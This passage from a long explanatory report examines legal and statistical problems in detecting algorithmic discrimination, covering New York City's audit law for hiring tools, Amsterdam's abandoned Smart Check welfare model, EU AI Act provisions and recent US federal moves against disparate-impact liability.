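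Kim and Eisler concede that few plaintiffs have won such cases. They blame a lack of information rather than the law, because applicants often don't know that an algorithm was involved and see only their own results. They treat obstacles such as trade secrets and uncertainty about vendors' liability as secondary. But the lack of information and the law are hard to separate in the Workday case. By 2026 the plaintiffs knew which software to suspect, who used it and that bias tests existed, yet rules about privilege and the control of documents kept them from getting the most useful data. They could still seek records from the employers, but they would have to ask hundreds of companies instead of one.

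### Fifteen enforcement actions

Other investigations have met similar difficulties. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US civil enforcement actions, including lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators. Their list is not complete, because US courts and agencies keep separate records and do not publish all of them. They identified five areas where research on fairness doesn't give investigators what they need:

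- **Less discriminatory models.** Investigators have no efficient way to find a fairer model that is equally accurate. Allstate, an insurer, settled a case over racial differences in its premiums by agreeing to adopt a new pricing algorithm, but the settlement documents don't describe how anyone developed it.
- **Bias that spreads between systems.** SafeRent's scores for prospective tenants relied partly on credit scores, which the plaintiffs said already put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The company settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring. Researchers more often study how to repair one biased score than how its effects build up in later systems.
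- **Measuring the disparity.** Regression analysis was enough for New York's financial regulator to conclude that the Apple Card did not discriminate unlawfully. Meta's housing advertisements needed a new method, so the company agreed to build a system that narrows the demographic gap between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who actually see it.
- **Missing information about the system.** Academic tests usually assume complete data, but companies may keep poor records or hand over only some of them. Investigators may need to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code.
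- **Missing group membership.** Allstate did not record its customers' race, so nobody could notify the people who might have belonged to the class.

The last four problems have already arisen in the Workday case. The first problem will matter if the plaintiffs reach the third step of the legal test. The stopping rule that Hays and colleagues proposed in 2026 could help with that problem, but only someone who has the training data could use it.

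### Getting the evidence to outsiders

Kim and Eisler propose three reforms that would reveal disparities without changing the definition of discrimination. The first would let testers sue over algorithms, as they already can in housing. Testers would submit invented applications. A federal court ruled in 2020 that using fictitious profiles for audits does not violate the main US law against computer hacking.

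These paired-profile tests would probably miss disparities that come from real differences in experience between older and younger applicants. Testers who applied through an employer's website would also see only the employer's reply, because Candidate Skills Match reports its rating to the employer.

The second reform would require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report their outcomes by protected group. Mortgage lenders already publish similar data under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Chien and colleagues note that when borrowers sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination in 2023, they could cite a regulator's research based on that data. Reports on hiring would also have to record which AI features each employer had switched on, because otherwise they might show a gap between groups without connecting it to the software.

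The third is a right for regulators to demand results for each group, but not source code or trade secrets. California already requires some businesses to assess the risks of their automated systems, but it does not require them to routinely file outcomes by group. A filing requirement might also weaken claims of privilege like Workday's, because one of Beeler's reasons for protecting the bias tests was that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

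An audit right does little if the regulator doesn't want to use it. The EEOC dismissed Mobley's charge, though it later supported his lawsuit, and the Justice Department has since turned against disparate impact claims. State regulators could use such a right under their own laws, which is one reason Lin's ruling on California law may matter well beyond Workday.

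## New York City's law requiring audits of hiring tools

New York City requires some employers to publish figures like those Mobley's lawyers could not get from Workday, though only for race and sex, not age. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the research institute Data & Society, called the law one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. The law is therefore an early test of how well outcome audits work when employers have to arrange them.

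### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) prohibits employers from screening applicants or candidates for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

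The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted that phrase narrowly. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs an audit if a tool's score makes up 40 percent of a decision and experience and a writing test make up 30 percent each, but not if all three have equal weight.

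The law also doesn't apply to searches for people who haven't applied for the job being filled, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. It therefore probably wouldn't cover Workday's Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters.

Auditors must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool and pass the results to its customers, but the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit took place.

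At least ten business days before using a tool, employers must tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process or an accommodation, but the employer doesn't have to offer another process.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without an audit is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost roughly $182,000 to $547,000. Missing notices count as further violations. The law sets no penalty for a bad audit result, and the employer can keep using the tool, although applicants can still sue under anti-discrimination law.

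### Turning scores into ratios

The auditor calculates 23 impact ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and category. The calculation is simple for a tool that accepts or rejects people. In one of the Department's invented examples, a résumé screener selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent), so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84.

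A tool that only gives scores has no selection rate until someone chooses a cutoff. The rule therefore uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the Department's second example, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit". About 54.3 percent of the men and 44.7 percent of the women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 44.7 / 54.3 = 0.82. The lowest ratio by race is 0.58, for white applicants compared with Hispanic ones. When the auditor combines race and sex, the lowest is 0.33, for Asian women. An auditor who compared only men with women would have found no ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule.

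Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that comparing the shares of each group that score above the median cannot reliably detect bias, because the groups may differ elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply, and 500 from each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are from group A, the interview rates are 15 percent for A and 5 percent for B, a ratio of 0.33.

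### What researchers found when they looked

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may be ignoring the law, may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that recruiters give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

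For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies used software to manage applications, though some of that software would not count under the law. The city had no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

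Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though none of these low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96 percent of the 386 ratios in their reports were above 0.8. If 4 percent of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about 61 percent of audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one.

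Auditors did not always use the same formula. In 54 percent of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group. In 16 percent of reports, the auditor used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real applicants for a meaningful analysis. The Department set no standards for such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results did not reflect how the tool treated anyone.

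### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The ratios leave out people whose race or sex the employer doesn't know. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits had such gaps, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those included. They calculated how far the missing people could move a group's selection rate. If x people are missing, and all of them belong to that group, its true rate lies between

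selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

The Department's résumé example has 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could range from 26.6 percent (170 / 640) to 65.6 percent (420 / 640), depending on how many of the 250 were selected. With the white rate unchanged, the impact ratio could range from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the published 0.84.

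That assumption is extreme. A milder one is that Black people make up the same share of the missing people as of everyone else. About 38 of the missing people would then be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.77 and 0.94, so the tool could either pass or fail the four-fifths rule. Across the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70 percent of the ratios under the extreme assumption and 28 percent under the milder one.

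Lenders that lack data on race estimate it from surnames and addresses, but the Department does not allow auditors to do this. An auditor could still report how often the tool selected people of unknown race, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If that rate were far from the rate for everyone else, it would suggest that the published ratios are unreliable.

### Pooled data

Auditors may combine data from several employers who use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This helps small employers, who may have too few applicants for a useful test, but combining the data can hide a disparity that exists at each employer.

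Suppose two employers use the same tool. Employer 1 is harder to get into, and most of its applicants come from group A. Employer 2 is easier to get into and attracts most of the applicants from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer 1 | 1,200 of 6,000 (20%) | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 1,600 of 4,000 (40%) | 2,400 of 8,000 (30%) | 0.75 |
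| Both together | 2,800 of 10,000 (28%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) | 0.96 |

Members of B do worse at both employers, and with this many applicants, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. But both employers could publish a ratio of 0.96. The gap almost disappears when their data are combined because 80 percent of B's applicants went to the employer that accepts a larger share of applicants, compared with 40 percent of A's.

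Pooling can also produce a gap where none exists. If Employer 1 accepted 20 percent of both groups and Employer 2 accepted 40 percent of both, the combined rates would be 28 percent for A and 36 percent for B. Group A's ratio would be 0.78, although neither employer treated the groups differently. An auditor can avoid both errors by calculating the ratios separately for each employer, and for each type of job if there are enough applicants.

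Readers of the published audits usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from the same analyses in their reports on tools from the vendor HireVue.

### Small groups, errors and alternatives

An audit that calculates 23 ratios will include some tiny groups. In the Department's résumé example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate.

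That rule depends on a group's share of the data, but the reliability of a ratio depends on the number of people in the group. In the culture-fit example, the auditor must calculate a ratio for four Pacific Islander women because they make up 2.4 percent of the 168 applicants. In an audit of a million people, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000, even though it could be measured very precisely.

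A good ratio can also hide mistakes about who is qualified. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each group are qualified. The tool selects exactly the 50 qualified applicants from A, but it selects 25 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants from B. Both groups have a selection rate of 50 percent, so the ratio is 1.00, even though the tool rejected half of B's qualified applicants and selected unqualified applicants from B in their place.

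None of the required calculations compares the tool with another tool or with the employer's previous hiring method, so the audit provides no evidence about whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. The Department had found one problem when it reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

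The Department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the right office. Even a working hotline would probably have produced few complaints, because the Department asks people for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice would rarely know. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

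The Department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling, staff training and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools and would benefit if more employers commissioned audits.

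The Department has changed since then. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the Department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the Department more money and staff, and it now has a research and data analysis division. Its priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so only part of the new capacity will go to hiring. WilmerHale still advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately requires a study and public report on how such tools affect employees.

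### The case for the law

Despite these faults, the law has produced public data that hardly existed before. Because employers had to post their audits, Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 of them and publish the results for others to use. Anyone can read these figures, unlike Workday's privileged bias tests. A rejected applicant who finds a ratio of 0.7 on an employer's website has some evidence for the first step of a lawsuit before a judge has ordered the employer to disclose anything.

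Many employers published audit results that could be used against them, but some vendors and auditors used the audits as advertising. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor awarded passes on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

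Employers also have a reason not to publish the data, because plaintiffs could use it against them. An employer unsure whether the law covers its tool has to weigh the risk of creating evidence by publishing an audit against the risk of a fine, which has been very low so far. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register their tools with the city before using them, which would make it easier to check who had complied. The city would still need to check employers' claims that their tools are exempt.

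### What an auditor should receive

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But in practice the auditor depends on what the employer or vendor will provide. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said they often struggled to get the data they needed.

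Some reformers, including Kim and Eisler, would have auditors or regulators examine only a hiring tool's results. Such audits are cheaper and easier to compare, and companies have less reason to resist them. They also keep attention on what happened to applicants, which a persuasive explanation of the model's reasoning can obscure.

Others want auditors to see more. The possible kinds of access answer different questions:

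| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can then check |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions and applicants' groups | The gap in selection rates at each employer |
| Scores and employers' cutoffs | The gap at the cutoff each employer uses |
| Later job performance | Whether a score predicts performance equally well for each group, among people hired |
| The ability to run the tool | Whether changing a name or a career gap changes the score |
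| Training data, code and documentation | Whether the label is sound, and whether another model would have a smaller gap |

The first two rows would fix the problems with pooling and the median score without revealing how a model works. The last row matters most for the later steps of the legal test and for catching a faulty label like the hospital algorithm's.

Gerchick and colleagues favour broader access where feasible. One arrangement they suggest would let auditors run any tests they like on a model remotely, without seeing its weights. This would protect most trade secrets, but auditors would still need the training data, or the developer's help, to build an alternative model.

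According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), auditors need to review a company's governance and risk assessment before they can analyse disparate impact rigorously enough. This review could show who reads the audit and who has the authority to change the tool, which matters because the law does not require the company to respond to a bad result. But the review would depend more on the auditor's judgement than a ratio does, and the company being audited can choose the auditor.

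## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair and explainable welfare model

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model for discrimination much more thoroughly than New York requires employers to test theirs, and gave outsiders far more of the evidence. The city built the model to select welfare applications for its investigators to examine. It left out nationality and sex, chose a type of model that people can read, and corrected a bias its tests had found. But when the city tried the model on new applicants in 2023, the bias seemed to have reversed, and the city abandoned the project.

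The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated Smart Check with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave them the model and its documentation, but European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests. City staff ran the tests and returned totals for each group. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports wrote that, as far as the journalists knew, nobody had done this before. Gerchick and colleagues suggested similar remote access for New York's auditors. With this method, the journalists had to trust the city's totals, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

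### Why the city wanted a readable model

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The algorithm's inputs included whether a parent had Dutch nationality, but the families could not find out why the authorities had selected them.

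Amsterdam started work on Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers screen every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that with the model, fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

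The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that learns a separate graph for each input. One graph might show the risk rising with an applicant's second and third address and then levelling off. The model takes a value from each graph, adds the values, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone with the graphs can see exactly how much each input added to an applicant's score. Smart Check recommended an investigation if the score was above 0.56.

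The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city excluded nationality, sex and age, and tried to exclude proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer would check each recommendation, a second would investigate, and another employee would make the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) had warned that officials may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to avoid responsibility.

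Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was partly a matter of opinion. The model could therefore reproduce the caseworkers' prejudices, just as the hospital algorithm had reproduced unequal access to care by learning from spending records.

### What the welfare recipients thought

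The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also presented its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Council objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city planned to use people's data without enough openness or democratic control. The developers responded by removing age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

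The city continued. Elected councillors learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month in which it was due to start.

### Choosing a measure of bias

To find out whether the model treated groups fairly, the city had to decide which mistakes to count. The table shows four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the model before any correction. "Wrongly flagged" means that the model recommended investigating an application that did not warrant it.

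| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but disadvantaged Dutch nationals by the last, because its recommendations to investigate them were more often wrong. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that about 47 percent of applications from Dutch nationals and 60 percent of the others were labeled as deserving investigation.

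The city chose the false positive share, the measure in the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. However, equal shares would not give innocent people in each group the same chance of being investigated. About 40 percent of applicants without Dutch nationality did not warrant an investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 34 percent of those people, they would make up about 13.7 percent of all applicants without Dutch nationality, the same share as among Dutch nationals. But an innocent Dutch applicant would have a 26 percent chance of being investigated, compared with 34 percent for an innocent non-Dutch applicant.

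A more accurate model can reduce bias on several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* therefore goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

### Reweighting the past

In May 2022 the city tested the original model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30 percent more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14 percent more likely than women.

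The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. Their bias was the opposite of the model's, as they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The model had never used nationality, so the city could not remove it. Instead, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the cases that had not deserved investigation.

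The usual way to set such weights is to work out how many cases of each kind there would be if the label were unrelated to nationality, and divide that by the actual number. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, 500 from each group, and that 40 percent of the Western cases and 60 percent of the non-Western ones deserved investigation:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
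| Western, deserved investigation | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, did not | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, did not | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as deserving investigation. Even if people with a non-Western nationality tend to have more past addresses, the model can no longer improve its predictions by using the number of addresses as a proxy for nationality. It will still use the number of addresses if, within each group, people with more addresses make more errors. The developers need to know nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use it.

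On the old applications, the correction made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. But the city had corrected only for nationality, so the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the corrected model could also discriminate against a combination of groups, such as women with a migration background, even if it treated migrants fairly on average.

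### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. This time, an investigation could have real consequences for the applicant. The table shows which groups the caseworkers and each version of the model wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| Original model, old applications | Other nationals, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
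| Corrected model, old applications | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. These investigations were about as likely to find a problem as those chosen by caseworkers. The account on the city's platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has stronger evidence on accuracy because it obtained the pilot's totals, while the city's account gives no figures.

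"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, the women's rate would be 22 percent higher. The z statistic would be only 1.4, though, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If both error rates doubled, z would rise to 2.1, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. A pilot of this size could reveal a very large bias but not reliably rule out a moderate one.

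### Why the correction did not carry over

The excess of investigations came from the training data. More than half of the cases in it had deserved investigation, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. In normal work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

Suppose a score of 0.56 means a 56 percent chance that an application deserves investigation when half of all applications do. If only 7 percent do, the same evidence is much weaker. The odds become

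(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9 percent. At that threshold, most of the people the model flagged would have done nothing wrong. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not identify a cause. The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. Reweighting offsets the link between nationality and the label in the old cases, which reflect whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. For example, a correction that shifts the gap by 4 percentage points would remove a 4-point gap in the old data. But if the uncorrected model would have had a gap of only 1 point among new applicants, the same correction would create a 3-point gap against the other group.

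The old applications were also a poor test of the corrected model. Experts had re-examined only the applications that the original model flagged. If the corrected model flagged different people, the city had no equally careful judgement of whether they should have been flagged. Applicants' circumstances may have changed between 2021 and 2023, and some of the reversal may have been chance.

The city and the journalists found the bias by counting the model's mistakes in each group. The model's readability didn't help them find it. Its graphs could show how the number of addresses affected a score, but they would look the same whether the new applicants with many addresses were mostly Dutch or mostly not.

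### Whether the safeguards worked

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate, and he later told councillors that continuing would have been very difficult to justify. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

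Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not think the results justified giving up. He wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Defenders of the project can also argue that the safeguards worked, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results, and stopped before it could affect many more.

De Zwart believes the mistake was thinking that anyone could engineer fairness into such a system. He questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes from more than ten years of research that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in policing, social security and migration. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks public algorithms, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

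The pilot worked as a safeguard where earlier checks had failed. Expert reviews, the removal of proxies, and bias tests on old data had all suggested that the model was ready. The city's Algorithm Register now lists the model as out of use, but the entry still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic. Of everyone the city consulted, the members of the Participation Council had the least technical expertise but came closest to predicting the result.

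Discrimination continued after the city stopped the model, because caseworkers resumed the screening that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was a decision too. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

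### How European law would judge the model

The algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal used nationality itself, whereas Smart Check raised the question of indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. As in the US law of disparate impact, nobody has to prove intent.

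The directive covers social protection but not differences of treatment based on nationality. An applicant challenging the original Smart Check model would therefore have to argue that the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities reflected a disadvantage based on ethnic origin. If a court presumed discrimination from that evidence, the city would have to justify the model.

Preventing wrongful payments is a legitimate aim, and the original model might have been an appropriate means if it found errors better than caseworkers did. But the city would have struggled to show that the original was necessary once a reweighted version seemed to work as well with a much smaller gap. In the United States, the plaintiff has to produce such an alternative, whereas in Europe the defendant's justification has to address whether a less harmful method would do. The pilot would have weakened the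 city's case further, because a model that leads to more investigations without choosing them any better is hard to defend as appropriate or necessary.

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule to define a "particular disadvantage". *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical measures of bias match the legal test. A simple model can also discriminate. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a short set of rules to help decide which students to check, and those rules contributed to indirect discrimination, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

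### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets additional requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed the Act's timetable and its rules on data for bias testing.

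A developer cannot compare ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity, but EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, health and religion. The AI Act originally had a narrow exception for testing high-risk systems. Article 4a has broadened that exception since July 27, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. Developers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must also protect people's rights and show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* explains.

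Amsterdam could test for bias by sex, age and nationality without this exception, because privacy law does not class those as sensitive data. The exception would matter for a direct test by ethnic origin, which the Race Equality Directive protects. The researchers who studied the student finance agency offer a tool that can partly replace such tests by searching for signs of bias without data on demographic groups. If such tools work well enough for a particular system, its developer may find it harder to argue that sensitive data are strictly necessary.

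The law already permits testing for bias but does not yet require it. The requirements for high-risk systems like Smart Check were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms their interests. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right seems to have applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date, because Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed obligations as those in the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections, so an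 organisation could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

A court would also have to decide whether sending an application to investigators is a significant enough decision for Article 86 to apply. If it is, someone in the Dutch parents' position could now demand to know why an algorithm flagged them. An applicant flagged by Smart Check might learn that several past addresses and an earlier benefit claim had made the model more likely to flag them. They would still need the city's figures for each group to find out whether the model wrongly flagged people of their nationality more often, and Article 86 does not require the city to provide those figures.

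## The US government's case against disparate-impact liability

The EU has made it easier for developers to test their models for discrimination, while the US government has been removing one of the main reasons for American companies to test theirs, the risk of disparate-impact liability. Since April 2025, the government has told agencies to stop enforcing the doctrine, deleted it from several sets of regulations, and argued that the usual reading of it in employment law is unconstitutional.

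### What has changed, and for whom

President Trump began the campaign against disparate-impact liability in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the order directed agencies to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible" and to reconsider pending cases and court-approved settlements that relied on it. The order also directed them to explore whether federal law could override state versions of the doctrine. A Justice Department press release quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That overstates the law, since an employer may keep a practice with a disparate impact if it has a good enough reason.

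The most ambitious step was the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued on June 9, 2026. The Office is the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. In response to a question from Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, it concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were unconstitutional as her agency interpreted them.

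| Date | Federal action | What it changed | Whom it affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 | Told agencies to stop using the doctrine where they could | Federal agencies |
| December 2025 | Justice Department rule on Title VI | Removed the ban on unjustified racial effects | Organisations the department funds |
| June 9, 2026 | Opinion on Title VII | Advised a much narrower reading of the doctrine | The EEOC, and perhaps other agencies |
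| June 12, 2026 | Opinion on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Advised that the Act creates no disparate-impact liability | Federal credit regulators |
| July 21, 2026 | CFPB credit rule, published in April, took effect | Removed the doctrine from Regulation B | Lenders |
| July 23, 2026 | HHS rule on Title VI | Removed the doctrine from HHS's rules | Organisations HHS funds |

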